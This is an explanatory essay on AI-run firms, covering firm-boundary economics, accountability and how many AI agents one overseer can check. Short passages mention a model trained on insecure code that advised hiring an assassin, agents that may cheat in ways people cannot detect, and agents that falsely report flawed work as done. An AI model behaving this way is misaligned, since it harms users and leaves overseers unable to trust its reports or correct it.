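# Firms run mostly by AI agents, and who answers for companies with very few employees

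## What a firm run mostly by AI agents is

An AI-run firm is a business in which AI agents make most of the day-to-day decisions, whether or not people do physical work for it. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out tasks over many steps. If a shop owner tells an agent to keep the shelves full, it can look up what has sold, compare suppliers' prices, place an order and check the delivery note. Businesses have long used machines to automate single jobs, but an AI agent can do much of the office work, and some of the management, that companies used to hire people to do, because it needs only a goal and not a list of steps.

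*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of the term, and even the companies that build AI agents stress different things. OpenAI emphasises that the system does a task on someone's behalf, while Anthropic emphasises that the model directs its own process and use of tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 30 products, used a working test with four properties. The software had to make consequential decisions without constant input from its user, break a broad objective into smaller ones, change things through other software instead of only conversing, and cope with vague instructions and new tasks. The bar was fairly low, since software could meet the condition about objectives by using other programs three times unaided, from an instruction that did not spell out the steps. An assistant that books a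 meeting might pass, and so would a system that runs a purchasing department.

Economists have mostly studied AI as a tool that firms buy and use in production. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue that this leaves out software that makes deals of its own. Their example is an AI agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. They also describe OpenAI's five stages of AI progress, in which stage 3 is agents that act for a user over several days and stage 5 is AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. An AI-run firm does not need stage 5 AI, since people may still own the firm, work in it and overrule the software.

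### The firm and the company

In economics, a firm is an organisation: people, equipment and software that work under common direction to make or sell something. A company is a legal entity. Once the state has registered it, it can own property, sign contracts, borrow, sue and owe damages in its own name. A corner shop is usually one firm and one company, but a hotel chain may be one firm spread over several hundred companies. Many registered companies do no business.

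AI agents can do nearly all of a firm's work without changing the company's legal form. An agent may choose the premises and negotiate the rent, but the company is the tenant, and a person signs the lease on its behalf. In 2025 the consultancy BCG described a hypothetical "AI-only firm" with no employees and AI agents in every post, including chief executive. No true example existed at the time. BCG noted that no jurisdiction recognised AI as a legal person, so it expected human founders to keep signing documents and carrying fiduciary duties, meaning the legal duty to put the company's interests ahead of their own.

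### Four ways to count the people

People who call a business tiny usually mean it has a small headcount. Headcount is the number of people on the company's own payroll, so it leaves out contractors and suppliers' staff who do the company's work.

It also doesn't show how many people make decisions. Some of those people are overseers, meaning they have both the authority and the information to stop or correct what an AI agent does. An owner who could switch the software off but never looks at what it is doing is not an overseer, and neither is a clerk who can see that a price is wrong but lacks the authority to change it.

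Another group is the people a court or regulator can hold responsible, through a claim for damages, a fine, a ban from running companies or, in serious cases, prison. This group can include people who did not make the decisions or are not on the payroll.

Three invented businesses show how much the counts can differ. In the first, an owner forms a company, rents a shop and installs an AI agent as manager. The agent orders the stock, sets the prices and draws up the rota, while two clerks serve customers and fill the shelves. The owner reads a weekly summary and can overrule anything in it. A real shop, Andon Market, runs in much the same way. In the second, a founder sells glasses by post with forty AI agents, which write the advertisements, answer customers and reorder frames. Opticians at another firm check the prescriptions, and a contract laboratory grinds the lenses. The third is a holding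 company, which exists only to own shares in three companies that run factories. It has no staff and uses no AI, and its three directors meet four times a year.

| Invented case | Headcount | People on other payrolls who do the work | People who decide | People whom the law can reach for the firm's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop with an AI manager | 2 | About 15, part of the time | 1 | The owner, as director; the clerks for their own wrongs |
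| Founder with forty AI agents | 1 | 120 | 1 | The founder; people at the suppliers for their own part |
| Holding company | 0 | 900 | 3 | The three directors |

In each case a claimant can also sue the company itself. The holding company has the smallest headcount of the three because of how lawyers set it up, and they were setting up such companies long before AI agents existed. If the spectacle seller hired all 120 opticians and technicians, its headcount would rise from 1 to 121, but its AI agents would do the same work as before. If the shop's owner stopped reading the weekly summary, the shop would lose its only overseer while its headcount stayed at two.

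Medvi, an online seller of weight-loss treatment, is a real company similar to the spectacle seller. PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here* (2026) describes it as having two employees and using other firms to provide its doctors and pharmacies.

### Grades of delegation

A business can use AI agents and still hand over very little control. Engineers have graded levels of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) begins its history of these scales with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels named after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

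Four grades are enough to describe how much a business leaves to AI. In the first, AI is a tool. The shop's owner asks it for a draft letter to a supplier, corrects the draft and sends it. In the second, AI acts after approval, so the AI agent prepares the whole order and waits for the owner to approve it. In the third, AI acts and reports exceptions. The agent places orders itself and passes to the owner only the cases it cannot settle or those above some limit, say $5,000. Passing a case to a person is called escalation. In the fourth, AI sets the plan. The agent decides that the shop should sell house plants instead of stationery, and the owner watches the results. An AI-run firm belongs in the third or fourth grade. These grades only roughly match Feng and colleagues' levels, because those levels describe a user's involvement in a given task, whereas in a firm it also matters who chose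 the task.

Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable AI agent to consult its user before every step, and can let a weak one run unattended on a narrow calculation. If that is right, better models do not by themselves move a firm up the grades, because someone has to decide to give the agents more autonomy.

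The choice may be less deliberate than it sounds. Users of Claude Code, a programming tool, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests probably concerned safe, routine commands, but Anthropic also suspected that users were approving out of habit. In August 2026 it made automatic running the default on several of its plans, after its own tests found that this did at least as well as manual review. If a firm's staff approve every request without reading it, they have authority but no information, so the firm has arguably left the approval grade before anyone changes the setting. Feng and colleagues also count other AI agents as users, so an action can have an approval on record that no human ever saw.

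Business products already allow the upper grades. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 30 products at the end of 2025. They found that on the platforms companies use to build their own AI agents, people set the triggers and limits by hand, but once an agent is live, an incoming email or a database change can set it off, often with no person involved while it works. Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and four had none. On some business platforms, the owner could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment, which is a crude form of an overseer's authority.

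### Accountability

Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain an action, others can find out what happened, and a sanction can follow. Suppose the AI manager leaves a recalled toy on the shelf and the toy injures a child. The parents need someone who must answer to them, which will be the company and perhaps its owner. They also need to learn whether the recall notice arrived and what the AI manager did with it. A court needs something to act on, such as the company's assets, its insurance or the owner's right to run a business.

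A small headcount most plausibly weakens the information. In an ordinary chain of shops, a buyer, a branch manager and a warehouse worker might each have seen the notice, and any of them could have objected at the time or testified later. In a firm with one founder and forty AI agents, nobody may have seen it. Software can make up for some of this, since a complete log is better evidence than three people's memories. But Staufer and colleagues found detailed records of actions in only 10 of the 30 products they studied, and 12 had no usage monitoring or, at most, told users when they had hit a limit. Those products will have changed since. Even if a log is perfect, the founder may be the only person with access to it.

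The other parts of accountability depend less on headcount. An answerable party can be easier to find in a very small company, because a sole founder has no other department to blame. Responsibility is less clear when it comes to the software, because, as Staufer and colleagues observe, an AI agent on a business platform is the joint product of the platform and its customer, and neither fully sees what the other contributed. How effective a sanction is depends mostly on the company's assets and insurance, and a company with two employees may be rich or own almost nothing.

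### The one-person billion-dollar company

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known forecast about very small firms. He told the Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian that a group of technology executives had a betting pool on the year the first one-person company worth a billion dollars would appear. Such a company, Altman said, "would have been unimaginable without AI and now will happen". *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?* (Confino, 2024) made the remark widely known in February 2024 and places the interview at a conference the previous September. (A unicorn is a private start-up valued at $1 billion or more.) In a fuller version, in Every's *The One-person Billion-dollar Company* (2024), Altman expected ten-person companies with billion-dollar valuations "pretty soon".

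This forecast is about valuation and headcount, and it leaves out people on other payrolls. Dan Sutera, a start-up founder whom Confino interviewed, wanted "an asterisk" beside any winner who succeeded by hiring contractors. Some very small companies had very large valuations before AI agents. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. The dating site Plenty of Fish made $10 million in profit in 2008 with its founder as the only employee, though it had about 75 employees when it was sold in 2015.

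### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. In the latest figures, 25.0% of US establishments use it and 28.2% expect to within six months, according to a Goldman Sachs report of 1 December cited in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The usage rate was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable because the Bureau widened its question that month from AI in "producing goods or services" to AI in any business function.

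The percentage varies with firm size but does not rise steadily with it. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged six rounds of the survey up to early October 2026 and found 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees, 21.1% for those with five to nine, and 23.3% for those with one to four.

Other measures give much higher numbers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) found that about 55% of US workers had used AI for at least one task at work. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) used payments data and found that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. Nine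 in ten of those executives reported that it had no effect on employment over the past three years.

These figures don't measure how much work firms delegate to AI. A business that used AI once in the past two weeks to edit an advertisement counts as a user, and so does one run entirely by AI agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, using survey data. Among US firms that used AI around the turn of 2026, 66% used it only to assist with tasks, and most of those that had replaced tasks had replaced only a few. The survey found AI-related job cuts in only 2% of firms, though they were more common where firms used AI in more of their functions. So AI-run firms are probably a very small part of the 25%.

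The Bureau would miss some of these firms anyway. It surveys only businesses with employees, as Bonney and colleagues explain, and only about one in ten responded. A founder who has forty AI agents and draws no salary isn't counted in the statistics.

How large AI-run firms will become is therefore an open question, and it needs separate answers for sales and payroll. The other question is who is accountable when something goes wrong at a firm with only one person, or almost nobody, behind it.

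## Why firms have boundaries and how AI agents move them

The firm boundary is the line between what a company does itself and what it buys from others. A bakery that mills its own flour has a wider boundary than one that buys flour, even if the two sell the same amount of bread. Economists have studied where that line falls for about ninety years. Their answers all start from some difficulty in human dealings, such as the time it takes to find a supplier, the temptation to cheat a partner, or the difficulty of foreseeing everything a contract should cover. AI agents may change all of these, with some changes widening the boundary and others narrowing it.

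### The cost of using markets

Coase (1937) began *The Nature of the Firm* by asking why anyone needs managers if prices can coordinate production. Economists of the time described prices as moving labour and materials to where they are worth most, but prices do very little inside a firm. A worker who changes departments usually does so because a manager ordered it.

Coase argued that firms exist because using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out the prices, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of those contracts with one, in which a worker agrees, for a wage, to follow directions within certain limits. The employer settles the details later. This arrangement is most useful when the buyer can't say in advance what the work will be. A shop can order 200 notebooks in January for delivery in March, but it can't list that far ahead everything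 an assistant should do on a busy Saturday.

Coase also asked why one giant firm doesn't do everything. He thought that each extra transaction costs more to organise as a firm grows, and that managers of a large firm make more mistakes about where to put people and materials. A large firm may also have to pay more for staff or other inputs. So a firm expands until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm.

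Transaction costs are the costs of using a market. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that these costs are largely human work: learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies. AI agents could do this work at very low marginal cost. A founder who would have telephoned three lens laboratories can have an AI agent ask fifty. This weakens Coase's premise that using a market is costly, but AI agents can't remove some transaction costs. Coase noted, for example, that a sales tax applies to a purchase between two firms but not to the same work done inside one firm.

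Coase decided what lies inside a firm by asking who directs the work. A rented AI agent is an odd case because the business rents it on the market, on a supplier's terms, but then directs it in detail. Coase accepted that no sharp line exists and gave the example of Lancashire weavers, who could rent power and floor space and get looms and yarn on credit. A founder with forty rented AI agents also buys in almost everything, but directs the agents as a manager would. By Coase's definition, the agents' work is probably inside the firm, so a firm with only one person can be large.

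### Which cost falls more

AI agents can make both managing and buying cheaper, so they could make firms larger or smaller. Coase met the same problem with the telephone. He argued that it tends to make firms larger because it lets a manager organise work at a distance. But he added in a footnote that most inventions change both costs, and that firms would get smaller if the telephone reduced the cost of using markets more than the cost of organising.

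Suppose a business needs 100 tasks done. Buying any one of them costs *m* in searching, bargaining and contracting. Coordinating the *n*th task in-house costs *c* × *n*, so the tenth task costs ten times as much to coordinate as the first. The work itself costs the same either way. The firm keeps a task as long as *c* × *n* is no more than *m*, so it keeps *m*/*c* tasks and buys the rest.

| Case | *m* | *c* | Tasks kept in-house | Total coordination cost of 100 tasks |
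|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI agents | 40 | 1 | 40 | 3,220 |
| *m* falls by 75%, *c* by 50% | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 905 |
| *m* falls by 50%, *c* by 75% | 20 | 0.25 | 80 | 1,210 |
| Both fall by 50% | 20 | 0.5 | 40 | 1,610 |

The firm halves in size in one case, doubles in another and stays the same in the last, although its total coordination cost falls by at least half in all three. So large savings from AI agents aren't enough to predict which way the boundary will move. In general, if *m* falls by a fraction *a* and *c* by a fraction *b*, the number of tasks the firm keeps is multiplied by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*).

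The result also depends on how steeply in-house costs climb. If the *n*th task costs *c* times the square root of *n*, the firm keeps (*m*/*c*)² tasks, as long as it has that many to do. Halving *m*/*c* then cuts the firm to a quarter of its size. If AI agents mainly help managers cope with size, in-house costs would climb less steeply, and small differences between the two costs could move the boundary a long way.

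The model treats tasks as separable, but Coase saw that often they aren't. A firm that wants to stop buying from a supplier may have to take over everything the supplier does. The spectacle seller in the earlier example might want to coat its own lenses, but if the laboratory grinds and coats them in one process, the seller has to take on both steps or neither. So real boundaries probably move by several tasks at once. The model also counts tasks, not people, so a firm could go from 40 tasks to 80 while cutting its payroll.

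### Specific assets and opportunism

Coase treated market transactions mainly as inconvenient. Oliver Williamson, in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), explained that some are dangerous because they involve specific assets, which are worth much more in one trading relationship than anywhere else.

Suppose the lens laboratory pays $500,000 for a machine that fits only the founder's unusual frames, and the machine would be worth $100,000 in any other use. Once the laboratory has paid, the founder can demand a lower price. The laboratory will do better to accept any price that earns it more than the machine could earn elsewhere, so up to $400,000 of its investment is at risk. Economists call this hold-up. A contract could fix the price, but people can't foresee every dispute, and Williamson assumed that some people will exploit the gaps by deceit as well as by hard bargaining,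 which he called opportunism. A laboratory that expects this may refuse to buy the machine. One solution is for the founder to buy the laboratory.

AI agents help draft contracts and watch for breaches, but a machine that fits one customer's frames still fits only those frames. Software may be easier to replace. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, argue that AI has made narrow software tools so cheap to build that a firm can discard one and change supplier with little loss. They make an exception for a company's main records, such as its accounts or customer files, which remain expensive to move. AI agents may also create new specific assets. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, consider suppliers that depend on an orchestrator, an AI agent that chooses tools and divides work among them. A supplier that spends money adapting its product to one orchestrator's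 way of ranking suppliers can't recover that money elsewhere. The orchestrator's owner can then squeeze the supplier much as the founder squeezes the laboratory.

Opportunism can persist when AI agents negotiate, because they act for people and companies that want money. Hadfield and Koh observe that an owner can choose an AI negotiator's preferences much more freely than a human negotiator's, for example by making it less eager to settle. If both sides do this, they may lose a deal that would have benefited both. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to negotiate for longer, because they are limited by computing power rather than a person's time. This helps someone looking for a summer rental, but it equally helps a buyer wear down a supplier that has no other buyers. Williamson's premise therefore seems to hold better than Coase's when AI agents do the negotiating.

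### Monitoring a team

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that an employer has no more power to command than a grocer's customer does. Either can do little more than stop dealing with the other party or sue. Alchian and Demsetz thought that team production sets a firm apart. When two people lift a heavy crate onto a truck, nobody can tell from the crate how hard each person lifted, so both are tempted to lift a little less. The team does better if someone specialises in watching. To give the watcher a reason to do the job well, the team lets the watcher keep whatever is left after everyone else has been paid, which makes that person the owner.

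Hadfield and Koh note that most people dislike work, whereas developers can, at least ostensibly, design an AI agent's rewards so that it doesn't shirk. Firms would then not need to monitor agents' effort, which would remove one difficulty of running large teams. Individual contributions may also be easier to separate if the product keeps detailed logs of what each agent did.

Hadfield and Koh also give the main reason for doubt, which is that a developer can't specify a reward that covers every situation, just as two companies can't write a complete contract. Nobody can therefore be sure what an AI agent is optimising. They cite an experiment in which a language model trained to write insecure code also advised a user with marital troubles to consider hiring an assassin. An AI agent that never slacks can still pursue the wrong goal, and groups of AI agents may find ways to cheat that people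 can't detect. The owner no longer has to watch for laziness but still has to check the results, and one person can check only a limited amount.

### Who controls what the contract leaves out

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divided contractual rights into two kinds. Specific rights are those the contract lists, such as a right to 1,000 pairs of lenses a week. Residual rights cover everything else. If the contract does not specify whether the laboratory must run its machines at night for a rush order, the owner of the machines decides. In this theory, ownership means holding the residual rights, and people buy it because listing every specific right would cost too much.

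If the founder buys the laboratory, the founder gains control of the machines, but the laboratory's manager loses it and has less reason to improve them. Grossman and Hart's rule is that one firm should buy another when control raises the productivity of the buyer's management by more than losing control lowers the productivity of the seller's. The purchase makes sense if better planning would add $300,000 a year and the manager's discouragement would cost $200,000. If the figures were reversed, the firms should stay separate.

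In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), Hart and John Moore extended the argument to employees. The owner of an asset can shut other people out of it, so ownership affects the choices of everyone who depends on the asset. A technician whose skill is useful only on the laboratory's machines, for example, will consider who controls them before spending years learning to use them.

AI agents make contract clauses cheaper to write, so companies can spell out more rights. Ownership still matters because even a long contract has gaps, since nobody foresees some events and courts can't check some facts. AI agents also don't train themselves in the hope of better pay, so Hart and Moore's point about workers applies to fewer people when agents do most of the work.

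It applies more strongly to the AI agents themselves, as assets. Unless its contract forbids it, the company that supplies an AI model can change it, raise its price or withdraw it. A founder with forty AI agents may hold residual rights over none of them. Hadfield and Koh explain that anyone can download and modify open-weight models, and a firm that runs one on its own computers regains much of that control. Shahidi and colleagues draw a similar contrast for shoppers, who can bring their own AI agent to a retail website or use what they call a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the website lends them. The website's agent fits the site better but may steer shoppers towards what benefits the website.

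The experience an AI agent gains from its work is also an asset. Klein and Wieczorek describe outside AI agents that become hard to replace because they learn from a customer's emails, drafts and failed negotiations. If the contract doesn't mention these records, whoever controls the system probably keeps the benefit. A firm that expects this has a reason to own the system, even if renting is cheaper today.

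### The case for smaller firms

The broadest premise for smaller firms comes from Shahidi and colleagues, who argue that much of how economies are organised reflects transaction costs, which are often the cost of human labour. They expect the line between making and buying to move if AI agents can do that labour for almost nothing. They do not predict that firms will shrink, and most of their chapter is about people who are shopping, renting or looking for work. That prediction also requires the cost of coordinating work inside a firm (*c*) to fall by less than the cost of using the market (*m*).

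The premise most open to doubt is that a market that is easy for one user stays easy when everyone uses it the same way. Shahidi and colleagues themselves point out that when applicants can send tailored job applications with almost no effort, employers receive so many that they find it harder to choose well. Similarly, if every buyer's AI agent asks five hundred suppliers for a quote, suppliers may stop answering or start charging. Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, already lets website owners charge AI agents for reading their pages. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely failed to.

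Klein and Wieczorek describe a more detailed mechanism. If the systems of all a business's outside suppliers have to work with one another, the business may need a connection for every pair, which means 45 connections for 10 suppliers and 4,950 for 100. If each supplier instead connects once to a shared technical standard, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, the business needs only 10 or 100. Adding the 101st supplier then takes one new connection instead of 100, so a firm can split its work among many small specialists without needing an unmanageable number of connections.

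Someone still has to check the work. For a task that involves *k* suppliers, Klein and Wieczorek put the checking cost at *b* × *k*^γ + *d* × *q* × *k*². The first term covers tests that a firm can reuse. If γ is below 1, doubling the number of suppliers less than doubles this term. The second term covers checks that the suppliers' results agree with each other, and *q* measures how interdependent their work is. For example, suppose *b* and *d* are 1 and γ is 0.5. If *q* is 0.01, going from 4 suppliers to 16 raises the cost from 2.16 to 6.56, about threefold. If *q* is 0.1, the cost rises from 3.6 to 29.6, about eightfold. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect their "headless" firm to suit research and analysis but not a bank's core ledger, where every entry has to agree with the others.

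They also accept that AI makes managing a large firm cheaper, but they think the deciding factor is how quickly knowledge goes out of date. In law, medicine, compliance and software, an outside specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over hundreds of clients, whereas a firm that does everything itself bears that cost alone in each field. They therefore expect firms in these fields to get smaller, except for a few enormous companies that run the layer connecting everyone else. Where knowledge is stable, as in logistics, manufacturing and routine transactions, they expect firms to grow.

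The weak point in Klein and Wieczorek's case is γ, which nobody has measured. They assume that it is below 1 and do not derive it, and they have not tested their prediction against data on firm sizes over time. They disclose that they founded Mantix, which builds infrastructure for this market. None of this makes them wrong. They also list the risk that the owner of the connecting layer could take control of identity, ranking or prices and charge everyone for access. That fee would be a new transaction cost, and it could offset much of the fall in existing ones.

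### The case for larger firms

Hadfield and Koh argue that the obstacles that have kept firms from growing without limit seem to be specific to humans. People can pass on only part of what they know, and slowly, while AI agents can exchange information almost instantly. If AI agents also don't shirk, *c* could fall a great deal.

One result would be economies of scale, meaning that cost per unit falls as output rises. A firm can use the data an AI agent produces as it works to improve that agent, then copy the improvement to all its other agents. People also pass know-how to colleagues, but more slowly and with losses. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents could keep learning from more data after people would have stopped improving. The firm that produced the most would then learn the most and have the lowest costs.

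The other result would be economies of scope, where one firm gains by operating in several industries. An AI agent trained for insurance claims might also be good at warranty claims. Cheaper coordination would also let one company maintain abilities that have little in common. Chen, Elliott and Koh modelled this in *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* (2023). In Hadfield and Koh's description of the model, firms can merge to combine their abilities or split to divide them, and keeping unlike abilities together is costly. As that cost falls and different markets come to value similar abilities, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

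If that is right, AI could improve steadily for years with almost no effect on firm sizes and then change them quickly, so a lack of movement in today's data would not be very reassuring. The square-root case above behaves a little like this, because the boundary gets more sensitive as the in-house cost curve flattens. Neither model predicts when a jump would come. Hadfield and Koh add that large firms do not necessarily have market power, and that market power does not necessarily harm consumers. Finding out whether sales have become more concentrated requires data.

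The argument about scale depends most on the claim that AI agents solve the problems of coordination and incentives, which is hard to reconcile with Hadfield and Koh's own warning that nobody can be sure what the agents optimise. Copies of the same AI agent also tend to make the same mistakes, so a fault that would have affected one clerk's work can affect all of a firm's work at once. And if the supplier of the AI model uses what it learns from a firm's data to improve the product for every customer, the advantage goes to the supplier, and a large customer gains little over a small one.

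The most doubtful premise of the conglomerate story is that separate markets will come to reward the same abilities. Klein and Wieczorek argue that general-purpose systems do badly in narrow trades because these depend heavily on local jargon and exceptions that a generalist has no reason to learn. Stronger models may weaken that objection. Both sides agree that *m* and *c* will fall, though none of these works measures either cost. They disagree mainly about which will fall further and in which industries.

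### What a firm has to defend as its own act

The arguments so far cover whether a firm does a task itself or buys it. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that a firm can buy the work and still keep the responsibility. They distinguish the interface boundary, where a user starts a task and software routes it, from the accountability boundary, where the evidence, review and sign-off sit. AI agents can move the first without moving the second. The spectacle seller's AI agent can collect a prescription and pick a laboratory in seconds, but if the lenses are wrong, someone still has to show who checked the prescription and what they checked it against.

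In Hydari and Muzaffar's theory, a firm can buy a task as a component if the output is cheap to verify and responsibility for it can pass to someone else, as with pulling figures out of documents. If either condition fails, as with the sign-off on an audit, the firm keeps the task. Many jobs include both kinds of task. A law firm, for example, might buy first drafts but keep control of what it files.

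In the same example, with *m* at 10 and *c* at 0.5, the firm kept 20 tasks. If it must also be able to defend each result, and gathering evidence about a supplier's work costs another 30 per task, then buying costs 40 and the firm keeps 80. Cheaper searching and contracting do not reduce the added 30. In some cases, a professional rule or a contract leaves the responsibility with the buyer whatever it pays.

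Outsourcing to AI agents can also create new work inside the firm. Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "rule debt" for decision rules that move from a company's formal systems into instructions for AI agents. For example, an employee might tell an AI agent to refund anything under $50 without asking. That rule may have no owner, no record of changes and no test, yet the company remains responsible for every refund. Someone eventually has to find such rules, test them and reconcile them with official policy.

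Their paper offers a theory and illustrations but no measurements, and one of its premises could change, because lawmakers, professional bodies and insurers can alter who may take responsibility for what. Klein and Wieczorek expect some medium-sized firms to survive as "trust boutiques", which sell accountability for work that AI agents do. If enough of them appear, a company could buy accountability along with the work, and this reason for keeping work in-house would weaken. The accountability wouldn't be cheap, because the seller has to charge for the risk of error, which depends on the value of the transaction and doesn't fall with the price of computing.

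Keeping responsibility in-house need not take many people. Klein and Wieczorek expect a firm that sells accountability to need far fewer staff than one that does the work, and the same may be true of a firm that only defends its own acts. Such a firm could buy 80 of its 100 tasks, give the other 20 to AI agents, and employ one person to review and sign. The signature has value only if that person actually reviews the work, and that depends on how many AI agents one person can supervise.

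## How many AI agents one person can supervise

Span of control is the number of workers or AI agents that one person can supervise. It largely determines how few people an AI-run firm can have. A firm with 1,000 AI agents needs 25 overseers if each can supervise 40, but only three if each can supervise 400. Economists have explained the limit partly by managers' talent and partly by their time.

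### Talent and time

In *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (1978), Lucas assumed that people differ in their talent for managing. In his theory, a firm is one manager plus the workers and equipment that person controls. A better manager gets more out of the same team, so better managers run larger firms.

A small difference in a manager's talent can make a large difference to team size. In a simple version of Lucas's model, a manager with talent *x* and *n* workers produces *x* × *n*^*a*, where *a* is below 1 because each extra worker adds less than the one before. If the wage is *w*, the most profitable team has (*a* × *x* / *w*)^(1/(1 − *a*)) workers. With *a* at 0.8, a manager who is 10% more talented runs a team that is 61% larger. If AI agents are easier to manage than people, and *a* rises to 0.9, the same difference in talent makes the team 159% larger. The economist Luis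 Garicano explains that Lucas needed a power function of this kind to match the observation that firms' growth does not depend on their size.

Geerolf (2016) objects that theories like Lucas's explain the lopsided distribution of firm sizes by assuming a lopsided distribution of talent. Those theories also don't identify what a manager of AI agents would run out of first. Garicano's theory is more concrete, since it treats the manager's time as the limit.

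Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, described firms whose workers learn to handle the common problems and pass the harder ones to specialists, called solvers. Suppose each worker takes on one problem per period, settles a share *z* of them and passes on the remaining 1 − *z*. Each question uses up a fraction *h* of the solver's period, even if the solver turns out not to know the answer. A team of *n* workers then sends up *n* × (1 − *z*) questions, which take *h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) of the solver's time. The solver is fully busy when that equals 1, so

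*n* = 1 / (*h* × (1 − *z*)).

The number of workers one solver can support is one divided by the product of the time each question takes and the share of problems workers pass to the solver. If a question takes a tenth of a period and workers pass on a fifth of their problems, one solver can support 50 workers. Improving the workers raises this number most when they are already good. Raising the share of problems they solve themselves from 50% to 51% lets the solver support 2% more workers, whereas raising it from 98% to 99% doubles the number.

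### AI agents as workers and as advisers

Ide and Talamàs (2023) added AI agents to this model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. In their version, all the AI agents have the same knowledge and computing power is plentiful, so people's time is the scarce resource. They compared AI that can work on its own, as a worker or a solver, with AI that can only advise people.

If AI can only advise, a firm can use it to replace the managers who answered workers' questions, but every piece of work still needs a human worker. The least knowledgeable workers gain the most, because they get cheap help and AI doesn't compete for their jobs.

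If AI agents can work on their own, a firm can have a person handle the problems they can't solve, or run them unsupervised and forgo the output from those problems. The economy produces more in total with such AI than with AI that only advises. The most knowledgeable people gain the most, since they can apply their expertise to the hard cases of many cheap AI agents. If AI can solve every problem, however, these people lose.

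Autonomous AI doesn't always widen the span of control. Ide and Talamàs illustrate their model with an economy in which people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each question takes a solver half a period. Before AI, the best solver supports about eight workers. If AI agents can settle 42.5% of problems, the best solvers switch to supervising them, but each can support only three or four, because the agents ask more questions than the best human workers did. The switch is still profitable because AI agents are cheap. If AI agents can settle 85% of problems, the best solvers can each support about 13. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), which also builds on Garicano, similarly finds that the best span can fall before it rises as automation of workers' tasks improves.

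In both Garicano's model and Ide and Talamàs's, a worker who can't solve a problem knows it and asks for help. An unsolved problem produces no output but does no damage. These assumptions poorly describe an AI agent that gets something wrong, reports the task as done and starts the next one.

### Answering questions and finding mistakes

Suppose an overseer works 40 hours a week, and each AI agent does 250 tasks a week and escalates 2% of them, or five. If each escalation takes the overseer 12 minutes, each agent takes up one hour of the overseer's week, so the overseer could supervise 40 agents. If better agents escalated only 0.2% of their tasks, the overseer could supervise 400.

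If 1% of tasks contain an error that no AI agent reports, 40 AI agents doing 10,000 tasks a week leave 100 unseen errors. With 400 agents there are 1,000, although the overseer is just as busy as before and the agents are no less accurate on each task. The overseer can find these errors only by checking work that nobody has asked about. Checking a random 5% of tasks at 6 minutes each takes 75 minutes a week per agent, which is more than the escalations take.

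| What the overseer does | Minutes per AI agent | Span of control | Unreported errors a week | Errors in the checked sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers escalations (2% of tasks) | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| Answers escalations (0.2%) | 6 | 400 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Answers escalations (2%) and checks 5% of tasks | 135 | 17 | 43 | about 2 |
| Answers escalations (0.2%) and checks 5% of tasks | 81 | 29 | 73 | about 4 |

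A tenfold fall in escalations makes the span ten times larger if the overseer doesn't check the AI agents' work, but raises it only from 17 to 29 if the overseer does. Even if the agents never escalated anything, the span with checks would be 32. So as AI agents get better at finishing tasks alone, the time needed for checking probably limits the span more than escalations do. Escalations may also fall either because the agents know more or because they fail to notice what they don't know, and the overseer can't tell which from the number of escalations alone.

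Checking a 5% sample of tasks misses most errors. It's mainly useful for estimating how common errors are, and even that takes time. The overseer of 17 AI agents checks about 212 tasks a week, which should include about two errors if the error rate is 1% and about four if it has doubled. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. After four weeks the expected numbers are about 8 and 17, which are much easier to tell apart, but by then the AI agents have done another 17,000 tasks. Checking every task would avoid this problem, but at 6 minutes a task the overseer could supervise only one AI agent.

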